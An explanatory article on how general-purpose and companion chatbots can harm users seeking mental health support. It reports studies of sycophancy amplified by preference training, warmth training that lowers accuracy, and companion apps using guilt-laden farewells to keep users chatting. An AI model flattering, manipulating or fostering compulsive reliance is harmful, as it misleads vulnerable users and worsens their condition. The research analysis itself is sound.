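# Emotional harm from general-purpose chatbots used for mental health support, and whether design for engagement can be made clinically safe

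## What general-purpose chatbots, engagement and clinical safety are

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company sells for any task, from fixing code to planning a holiday, and that no regulator has approved as mental health care. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. People nonetheless turn to them in distress, asking about panic attacks, rehearsing break-ups and sometimes writing about wanting to die. ChatGPT alone had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so even a rare kind of conversation involves many people. Clinicians and companies disagree about how these conversations affect users, and in particular about whether a product can be safe for someone who is unwell if its maker profits when users come back.

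A company makes a general-purpose chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, engineers train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, so it can continue almost any passage. Preference training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then adjusts the network towards replies that people rate higher, or that a second model trained to imitate their ratings scores higher. Raters judge a reply when they read it, and the standard procedure does not include checking later how the user is doing.

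Developers design purpose-built mental health chatbots to provide psychological support, often modelled on an established therapy, and some test them on patients. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot that a company sells as a friend or partner. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) instead groups products by what their makers claim for them. It puts Character.AI with ChatGPT, because neither maker claims that its product addresses mental health, and puts the therapy-style app Woebot in a separate group. Treating companion apps separately is useful for questions about repeat use, because their makers sell the relationship itself, whereas someone who opened ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet may only later start confiding in it, without having planned to.

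### Two people who come back every night

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by time spent, messages sent, return visits and subscriptions kept. It can increase without users' health improving.

A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) drives home from work and cannot shake the thought that he hit a cyclist without noticing. People with OCD have intrusive thoughts, called obsessions, and perform compulsions to relieve the distress. This man's compulsion is to ask for reassurance, which he used to get from his wife and now gets from ChatGPT. He asks whether a driver would feel the impact, and the chatbot replies, correctly and kindly, that he almost certainly would. He feels better for half an hour, then thinks of the wet road or a glancing blow and asks again. He sends five messages a night in the first week and sixty by the sixth. By then he has bought a subscription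 because he kept running into the free limit, and he has started driving back along the route to check for a body. Every measure of engagement has gone up, and he would probably rate most of the replies highly, but his OCD is getting worse.

Clinicians would recognise this pattern, in which reassurance relieves distress briefly but symptoms tend to get worse over time. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, read 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD and counted 31 that described compulsions involving AI, such as seeking reassurance, confessing, or handing over decisions. One poster suspected that friends saw an improvement only because the poster was now asking ChatGPT instead of them. The sample was not random and Barkhuff coded it alone, so the study can show that the pattern occurs but not how often. Among the exceptions, one poster found that AI reassurance reliably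 ended a spiral, and another reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions.

A second invented user, a woman with the same fear, sees a therapist each week for exposure and response prevention, the standard behavioural treatment for OCD, in which the patient faces the feared situation and resists the compulsion. She uses the chatbot to plan the next day's drive and to record how long the doubt lasted before it faded. She has told it not to answer if she asks whether she hit anyone. Like the first user, she opens it every night for six weeks and pays for it. By the end, she drives the route once and goes to bed. Some of the forum posters Barkhuff read were considering a similar use, but their plans are not evidence that it works.

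A company looking only at return visits and subscriptions could not tell these two people apart. They differ in long-term wellbeing, meaning how a person functions and feels over weeks or longer, as opposed to mood during a chat.

Clinical safety is the standard that a support tool should not worsen a user's condition, should recognise danger and should lead to suitable care. The chatbot failed the man on the first requirement, but it is hard to identify a single reply as the failure because the harm came from repeating the exchange sixty times. Each answer was accurate, and a clinician might have approved any one of them. Clinical safety is also more an aim than a settled test. In November 2025 the American Psychological Association was still urging policymakers to write standards for each category of tool, and researchers to define the criteria a chatbot should meet.

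The man's case also shows that a chatbot can cause harm without sycophancy, which is agreement with or praise of the user that the facts do not justify. The American Psychological Association treats sycophancy as a large part of the risk because a chatbot that validates whatever the user believes can reinforce distorted thinking and help the user avoid a challenge they need. That worry is plausible for someone who believes the neighbours are plotting, but the chatbot tells the man the truth sixty times a night, so removing all its sycophancy would leave his problem roughly unchanged.

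Emotional reliance means leaning on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that displaces other people, care or obligations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) similarly distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment that interferes with the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Frequent use alone doesn't meet either definition, so the woman's nightly sessions don't count, because they displace nothing she needs. The man's sessions do count, because they have replaced conversations with his wife, who might by now have suggested he seek professional help.

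### What a therapist owes and what a provider undertakes

If the man had taken his question to a psychologist, the psychologist would first have tried to find out why he was asking. This assessment changes the response, because once the question looks like a compulsion, a good therapist declines to settle it and helps him tolerate not knowing. The American Psychological Association describes qualified providers as trained to both support and challenge patients, depending on what serves the patient. Providers answer to a licensing board, are bound by a professional code and have a duty to report potential harm to the patient or others, which limits confidentiality.

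Under the association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), psychologists aim to do no harm, to refer people to other professionals when their interests call for it, and to guard against financial and other pressures that might lead them to misuse their influence. The association describes these general principles as aspirational. Separate, enforceable standards cover confidentiality, assessment and the ending of therapy. Therapists who charge by the session earn more when patients keep coming, so they share a chatbot company's financial interest in return visits. But therapists have professional rules for handling that interest, and a patient who thinks they have abused it has somewhere to complain.

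A chatbot provider promises much less. OpenAI provides its service "as is" under its *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Users rely on the output at their own risk and agree not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI also forbids using the service for tailored advice that requires a licence, including medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen interpreted this rule as an open attempt to shift responsibility to users. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice and that its behaviour had not changed.

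Confidentiality is weaker too. OpenAI may use conversations to develop and improve its services, although users can opt out of model training. In slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, the American Psychiatric Association (2025) warned that people were being harmed by confiding in "non-confidential chatbots". It also warned that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, does not protect the data that wellness products collect.

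Users may leave whenever they like. OpenAI may close an account if it determines that the use could cause risk or harm to anyone, and it may discontinue a service with advance notice and a refund of any prepaid fees. None of these provisions depends on whether the user's mental health has improved. OpenAI can also replace the underlying model, as it did in August 2025 with GPT-5, which some users found colder.

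Providers resemble therapists most closely in how they handle referral. OpenAI trains its models to direct people at risk to crisis helplines. Since May 2026 it has also let adults name one person whom it may alert if its systems and trained reviewers detect a serious self-harm concern. *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement, states that the feature does not replace professional care. OpenAI chose to build these safeguards, and its terms of use do not oblige it to keep them.

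### The charge against ChatGPT, and OpenAI's answer

In *Rethinking AI's Role in Mental Health with GPT-5*, an August 2025 essay in MedCity News, the psychologist Jenna Glover wrote that "ChatGPT was built for engagement, not clinical safety." Glover argues that mental health providers try to build a person's autonomy until they no longer need treatment, while most general-purpose chatbots produce replies meant to keep the person coming back indefinitely. In Glover's view, these chatbots validate users without discernment and cannot challenge them constructively, which can give someone in distress false reassurance, delay their seeking help, or feed delusions.

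Glover is chief clinical officer at Headspace, which sells mental health software and could benefit if people distrust general-purpose rivals. The essay ran in a column open to any contributor. Neither fact makes the argument wrong, but the claim about purpose needs evidence about how OpenAI trains its models or what its staff measure, and the essay offers none. Glover also acknowledges why people use these products: nearly 59 million Americans had a mental illness in 2024, and almost half went without treatment. For many of them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is nobody, so the contrast with a good therapist is a little unfair.

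In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, OpenAI had already denied that it aims to hold people's attention. It wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It also conceded that an update earlier in the year had made the model too agreeable, and said it had withdrawn the update and changed how it uses feedback.

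The company has since repeated this position. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which announced a test of advertisements, though not near conversations about mental health, states "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on its published rules for model behaviour, describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying that commitment requires someone to judge which time is beneficial. According to the essay, the rules are partly a target that current models do not fully meet.

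OpenAI's post of 4 August denies less of Glover's charge than it first appears to. The company says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It also hopes that people it helps will subscribe for the long term. Those are measures of engagement. OpenAI treats them as signs of benefit, which is reasonable for most tasks, since someone who keeps coming back for help with spreadsheets is presumably getting it. But for the man with the cyclist, coming back is the symptom. That narrows the disagreement to how often return visits by people in distress are a sign of benefit, and whether anyone at the company would notice when they are not.

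### What evidence could bear on the dispute

Glover's sentence conflates a claim about purpose with a claim about effect, and either could be true without the other. A company might seek return visits and do most users no harm, or sincerely want people to get on with their lives and still sell a product that makes some of them worse.

A company's public statements about its chatbot's purpose show what it is willing to be held to. Internal records would show what staff measured and rewarded, but outsiders seldom see them unless a court compels their release. Training studies provide indirect evidence by rewarding a model for replies people approve of and checking whether it becomes more sycophantic. A positive result shows that this kind of reward can increase sycophancy in the models studied, but not whether it harmed any user.

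Surveys and interviews can establish who confides in a chatbot and whether they think it helped. In the first week, the man would have sincerely said that it helped a lot. Company counts cover far more people, but they record only what users type.

Unlike surveys, randomised trials assign people by chance to different chatbots or amounts of use, so a difference between the groups some weeks later is probably due to the assignment. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduced one such trial, run with the MIT Media Lab, alongside a separate report by the company. But trials report averages, which can hide deterioration in a small group, and researchers cannot ethically assign people in crisis to a chatbot to see what happens. Results from purpose-built products also may not apply to general-purpose chatbots. The American Psychological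 Association pointed out in 2025 that the studies suggesting benefit had not included general-purpose chatbots, and that research on them had used methods too weak for strong conclusions.

When a company changes a chatbot for all users at once, their reaction gives some idea of how much they had come to depend on it, but there is no comparison group that kept the old version. Case reports and chat logs can show one person's decline message by message, in detail no trial offers, but they can't show how many others declined in the same way. Court filings may add previously unseen documents, but a plaintiff's claims in them remain allegations until a court has tested them.

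Finally, researchers can test the chatbot without a patient, by having a person or a model play one. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes a role very close to the man above: a user with OCD who describes how calming the reassurance is and hints at needing to check in whenever anxiety rises. The tester looks at whether the chatbot becomes the "primary reassurance ritual" or steers the user towards treatment and other people. Researchers can rerun this kind of test on every new model, which they cannot do with a trial. However, it shows only how the chatbot replies, not whether a patient would get worse. OpenAI also acknowledged in September 2026 that most evaluations in this area had concentrated on emergencies, so they could miss cases like that of the man asking about a cyclist.

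## How training for approval and repeat use shapes a chatbot's replies

A chatbot can become more flattering without anyone at the company intending it. Preference training moves a model towards the replies that raters choose, so if raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, training can amplify that preference.

### From raters' choices to the chatbot's replies

The developer has a model write two replies to the same prompt and asks a rater which is better. After many such comparisons, the developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

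$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

$r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. When they are equal, raters split evenly, and when $r_A$ is about 0.4 higher, raters pick A 60% of the time. The score reflects how often raters prefer a reply but not why, so a clear explanation and unearned praise can raise it equally.

Next the developer trains the chatbot to write higher-scoring replies. Unchecked, this can produce odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of replies have moved from the old ones. At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. That requires $r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi_{new}(y)/\pi_{old}(y))$ to be the same for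 every reply $y$, and solving for the new probability gives the tilted policy ("policy" being the researchers' word for a model's probabilities over replies):

$$\pi_{new}(y) = \frac{\pi_{old}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A small β means a weak penalty, and so a strong push towards high scores.

In an example with invented numbers, a user writes that her sister owes her an apology, and the model has only two possible replies. The flattering reply takes her side, and the candid one asks how her sister would tell the story. Before preference training, the model gives the flattering reply 20% of the time. Raters prefer it 60% of the time, so its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.405/0.2), or about 7.6. The odds rise from 1 to 4 to 7.6 to 4, so the model now gives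 the flattering reply about 65% of the time.

The result depends heavily on β. Flattery would rise to only 27% if β were 1, but to 94% if β were 0.1, far above the raters' 60% preference for it. If the raters were evenly split, flattery would stay at 20% for any value of β.

### When the mathematics predicts more sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the general conditions under which this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief stated or implied in the user's message. Their β is the inverse of the one above, so their results are restated here to match the example.

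Their first theorem covers any bounded measure of behaviour. The change that training produces equals the covariance, across the old model's replies, between the behaviour and $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by Z. For a yes-or-no behaviour such as agreeing, this becomes

$$\text{change} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the old share of agreeing replies, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and correcting replies. In the sister example that is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.59 − 1) / 2.32, or 0.455, which is the rise from 20% to 65%. If the old model never agreed with the false belief, $p$ would be zero and there would be nothing to amplify.

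A simpler condition is enough when training pushes only weakly toward high scores. Theorem 2 guarantees that sycophancy then rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. The guarantee no longer holds once the push is strong enough, because the exponential weighting increasingly favors the highest scores, and a few exceptional replies of either kind can reverse the effect. Theorem 3 gives a parallel result for a developer who skips the training, has the model write several replies and sends the user the highest-scoring one.

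Theorems 4 and 5 relate the scores to raters' choices. If those choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the average score favours agreement exactly when the raters' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing reply over a correcting one are positive. A few corrections that raters strongly prefer can outweigh many that narrowly lose, so the average can favour correction even when agreement wins most pairs. This happens, for example, if nine of ten possible corrections lose to the agreeing reply by 45 to 55 and the tenth wins by 99 to 1. If choices fit the formula only roughly, the result still holds when the raters' average preference is stronger than a bound set by the average misfit.

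The sixth theorem shows that the smallest change to training that stops the rise in flattery is a penalty on agreement with false beliefs. In the sister example, a penalty of 0.405 cancels the raters' preference and returns flattery to 20%, but no lower. A developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement during training, which is difficult because people often signal a belief only by how they frame a question.

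All six results assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. To test whether real reward models meet the condition, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, then generated 64 replies agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it for each question. Public reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the top-scoring reply from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

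*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how strongly raters lean towards agreement in three public datasets. Leaving out ties, its counts imply that raters preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF, where paid workers rated replies for Anthropic, and Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models. The figure was only 52.5% in Community Alignment, which sampled raters across five countries. In the sister example, a 52.5% preference would raise flattery from 20% to about 29%.

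Much of this preference for agreement is harmless, because raters often favoured agreement when the user was right. The datasets differed when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, as someone might during a family quarrel. In those cases, raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3 in HH-RLHF, but favoured the less agreeable one by 2 in Community Alignment. Who rates the replies, and under what instructions, seems to matter a good deal. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the preference is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. If so, ratings from a chatbot's own users would be riskier than ratings from strangers.

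Replacing the raters with another model doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness. The supportiveness scheme rewarded replies that "validate their views". Small models trained under 20 such schemes agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under schemes that favoured the opposite values. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to cause problems. Values picked at random sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

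### Where in training sycophancy appears

Between pretraining and preference training, developers usually train the model on written examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested whether sycophancy was already present by the end of that step. They used three small models whose developers publish a copy from each stage, and ran three tests on every copy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The Perez test measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinions. ELEPHANT measures how often its personal advice validates the user's emotions, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

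| Test | Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
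| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On personal advice, the test closest to emotional support, nearly all of the rise came before preference training. OLMo 3's largest increase on opinions, 11.7 points, came in a final training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, so raters' enjoyment of flattery is unlikely to explain it.

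These results don't contradict the theorems, which cover only how preference training changes the starting model and predict a fall where corrections score higher. But they do count against assuming that the increase from training is large. With the invented numbers in the sister example, a model that started at 75% would end at 96%, whereas Tülu 3 started at 74.5% on personal advice and ended preference training at 73.7%.

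Raters may still have influenced the small models indirectly. Frontier models that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning examples, and could have passed on a tendency to agree. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this. They also found that, in the data for all three models, the replies raters chose were more sycophantic on average than the ones they rejected. It is also unclear whether results from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters carry over to the much larger ones behind commercial chatbots.

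The finding moves some of the responsibility to the company. If sycophancy comes from the examples the company chose to train on, rather than mainly from raters' tastes, it is harder for the company to argue that it gave people what they asked for.

### Warmth and sad users

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, produced the effect without raters. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and fine-tuned versions factual and medical questions.

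The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap between the warm and original versions grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics showed almost no change except in the smallest model, and the warm versions refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these usual checks could therefore have missed the problem.

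Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to style, so as a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be cold and concise. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which makes warmth the likely cause. But the warmth training included validating language as well as empathy and informality, so the experiment can't show whether a model could learn to be kind without also learning to validate. The researchers suggest training on "warm but honest" disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies.

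Chatbots without extra warmth training also respond differently to someone who is unhappy. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They first asked each model to comment on "the narrator", then sent the same post as though the user had written it. Between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of critical verdicts disappeared in the second version. Only the first version asked for an evaluation, though, which may explain part of the drop.

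The comparison between moods doesn't have this flaw. When the researchers added a note that the user had been feeling lonely, the share of critical verdicts that models withheld rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points. A note about distress raised it by 10.3 points, and one about joy by 7.8. The result for joy weakens the idea that models go easy on vulnerable people in particular, since it was more than half the size of the effect for loneliness.

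On a second forum, for unpopular opinions, negative moods mostly led models to take no position, and seldom to endorse a view they had disputed. Li and colleagues call this avoidance evasive sycophancy. It isn't always a fault, because a therapist might also withhold judgment in the first minutes with someone in distress. But the therapist can return to the subject next week, and these tests covered only single replies.

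Many chatbots now keep information about a user between conversations. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so developers evidently have some control over it.

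### Whether people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them

Competition would tend to remove sycophancy if people disliked it when they encountered it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

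After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. They came from the chatbot's endorsement, since a friendlier, more human tone made no significant difference to either outcome.

Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and one of the imagined-dispute experiments, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the feature that causes harm "also drives engagement".

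That goes a little beyond what the study measured, which was a stated intention after one conversation. Nobody observed whether participants returned, and one session can't show whether the appeal lasts. The comparison chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, and there was no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the preference may therefore be a dislike of being told off, and the gap might have been smaller with a chatbot that tactfully raised the other person's side.

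Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest. This may make it hard for users to protect themselves, because someone who wants an honest second opinion may pick the flattering chatbot, believing it to be honest.

### Ratings, usage data and features that prolong a chat

Critics who say a company built its chatbot for engagement may mean any of several practices. The evidence so far concerns training on ratings and written examples. A company could also use records of what people do, such as whether they send another message or come back the next day, to reward the model in training or to choose which version to release. And it can add features that lengthen conversations without retraining the model.

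The mathematics of the tilted policy applies to any reward, including one for a return visit. In another invented example, the man with OCD asks his chatbot every night whether he hit a cyclist. Half the time it gives him a plain answer, and otherwise it encourages him to sit with the doubt. He comes back the next day after 90% of the answers and 70% of the encouragements. If the developer rewards each return visit with one point and β is again 0.2, training raises the share of plain answers from 50% to 73%, and a penalty on sycophancy would not prevent this increase.

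A company that never trains on return visits can still get a similar result by choosing between finished models. If it releases whichever of several versions brings more people back, it selects for whatever caused them to return.

There is much less public evidence about these uses of data in general-purpose chatbots than about the use of ratings. OpenAI has made statements about return visits and time spent, but they don't make clear how much weight it gives return visits when deciding which model to release. This question became pressing after OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made the chatbot overly agreeable.

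Researchers can study features that prolong a chat just by using the product. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 1,200 times across six popular apps. In 37% of cases the app replied with one of six tactics, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?"), a hint of something the user would miss, or language that refused to let the user go. The researchers included one of the six apps, a wellness product called Flourish, as a contrast because they expected it to use none of these tactics.

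In three sets of real chatbot conversations, researchers found that users said goodbye in 12 to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A tactic triggered by a goodbye therefore reaches the heaviest users most.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the manipulative farewells increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. The base is low, since people normally write little after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, rather than enjoyment. Some people stayed to find out what the chatbot had been about to tell them, and others to object. De Freitas (2026), in a webinar summary also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity no longer kept people chatting when they suspected manipulation.

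The audit doesn't show why the apps wrote clinging goodbyes. A designer may have asked for them, or a model trained on romantic fiction may have produced them without being told to. De Freitas and colleagues chose companion apps specifically because they are sold as relationships, so the results also shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT or Claude. The most visible feature OpenAI has announced for influencing how long people chat encourages them to take a break instead of keeping them in the conversation.

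Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies in which one reply contained a manipulative pattern. Participants readily spotted invasions of privacy and commercial bias, but often missed flattery and long-windedness or took them as normal for a chatbot. A few preferred the manipulative reply because they found it comforting or entertaining.

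### What the business model rewards

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, and De Freitas and colleagues argue that all of these reward longer use. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots have more mixed incentives, because they pay for the computing time each reply uses.

A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns money when a customer renews and spends a little on each message the customer sends. Its most profitable subscriber, like a gym's, renews every month and uses the service little, so the man who sends sixty messages a night is expensive to serve. But he subscribed because he kept reaching the limit on free use. Heavy use by free users costs the company money at first, but can earn it money by leading them to subscribe.

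Advertising removes much of this restraint. If an advertisement earns more than the reply beside it costs, each extra message is profitable, so the company has a reason to lengthen conversations as well as keep customers. OpenAI's decision to keep its test advertisements away from conversations about mental health reduces that incentive where it would be most dangerous, but only if the company can recognise those conversations. It may miss one in which a user in distress asks whether a driver would feel an impact, because that looks like a question about cars. Shi and colleagues also point to reports of conversational search services testing "sponsored follow-up questions", which would let advertisers pay to suggest the user's next message.

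Companies can reply that none of this pays in the long run, because people leave products that give bad advice and a business that depends on renewals has to keep their trust. The farewell study gives some support to this reply. It found that the tactics that kept people talking also made them more inclined to quit the app, speak badly of it and think the company legally liable. Needy or coercive language had the strongest effect. A company planning for the long term would drop these tactics.

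But that discipline depends on users noticing the problem. They notice when a chatbot begs them not to leave, but are much worse at noticing when one agrees with them too readily. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, they trusted the overly agreeable chatbot more. A user who gets a wrong spreadsheet formula finds out when the totals don't add up, and may cancel. But if a chatbot takes her side against her sister, she can't see how a conversation with her sister might have gone, and the chatbot's support gives her a reason to renew.

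## Who seeks emotional support from chatbots, and why: surveys, interviews and company counts

Estimates of the share of people who use chatbots for emotional support range from about 3% to more than half, mostly because researchers studied different groups and counted different things.

### Adults and teenagers

In *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, Gawel (2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. The share was almost half among users with severe psychological distress.

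These are shares of chatbot users, not of all adults. In the United States, 49% of adults had used a chatbot by mid-2026, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). If American users resemble those in the study, about one in six US adults has sought this kind of help.

OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a far higher figure from a December 2025 survey for George Mason University. Of the 507 respondents, 53.6% used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and about 15% did so daily. If 53.6% of all adults did this, they would outnumber the adults Pew found had ever used a chatbot for anything. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but the survey may have reached unusually many chatbot users,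 and "manage stress" could include asking for a breathing exercise before an exam, so one in six is the safer estimate.

Estimates for teenagers diverge even more. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had turned to a chatbot for mental health support. Use was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people, and mostly supplemented other help. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. But trying an AI companion is not the same as seeking mental health support, so the two countries may be closer than they appear.

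People who use chatbots for emotional support may not think it is wise. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*. Adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to use chatbots this way, but 49% of them thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help lonely people who relied on them, while 23% thought chatbots did more to help.

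### What ChatGPT's classifiers counted

Surveys depend on what people admit, but a company can run software over its users' conversations and count those that show signs of trouble. OpenAI published such estimates in October 2025, when ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
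| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The same person can show several kinds of sign and be counted in more than one row, so adding the rows would overstate the total number of people. The suicide row also leaves out anyone who only hinted at suicide.

The bigger uncertainty comes from how rare these conversations are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800,000 of the 800 million users are at risk and the software catches 80% of them, or 640,000. If it also wrongly flags seven in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 560,000 people. The total is 1.2 million, the same as in the table, but nearly half of the people flagged are not at risk, and the software has missed 160,000 who are. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate false positives to catch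 a useful share of real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

The counts also don't measure how ChatGPT affected users. A person may have been suicidal for months before opening the app, and may have felt better or worse after using it. The man who asks every night whether he hit a cyclist might not be counted in any row, since he doesn't mention suicide or a fondness for ChatGPT.

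Anthropic has also studied emotional conversations with its chatbot, Claude. According to Volpato and colleagues, users expressed more positive feelings as a conversation went on, and Claude rarely challenged them except for safety reasons, such as discouraging self-harm. The finding about feelings covers only mood during a chat, and the man with OCD would also report that his mood improved while chatting.

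### Why people already in treatment turn to a chatbot

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, found that the scarcity of therapy and the ready availability of chatbots explain less of this use than one might expect, at least for people who already have some care.

The researchers first read 230 Reddit posts by people who described using AI while in distress, and categorized why people turned to AI, how it behaved and how they felt afterwards. They then built a questionnaire from these categories and recruited 202 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. In the same period, each had also had suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves, needed emergency or inpatient care, or had symptoms of or treatment for a diagnosed condition. About half (51.5%) reported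 suicidal ideation, which here includes wishing to be dead as well as thinking of killing oneself.

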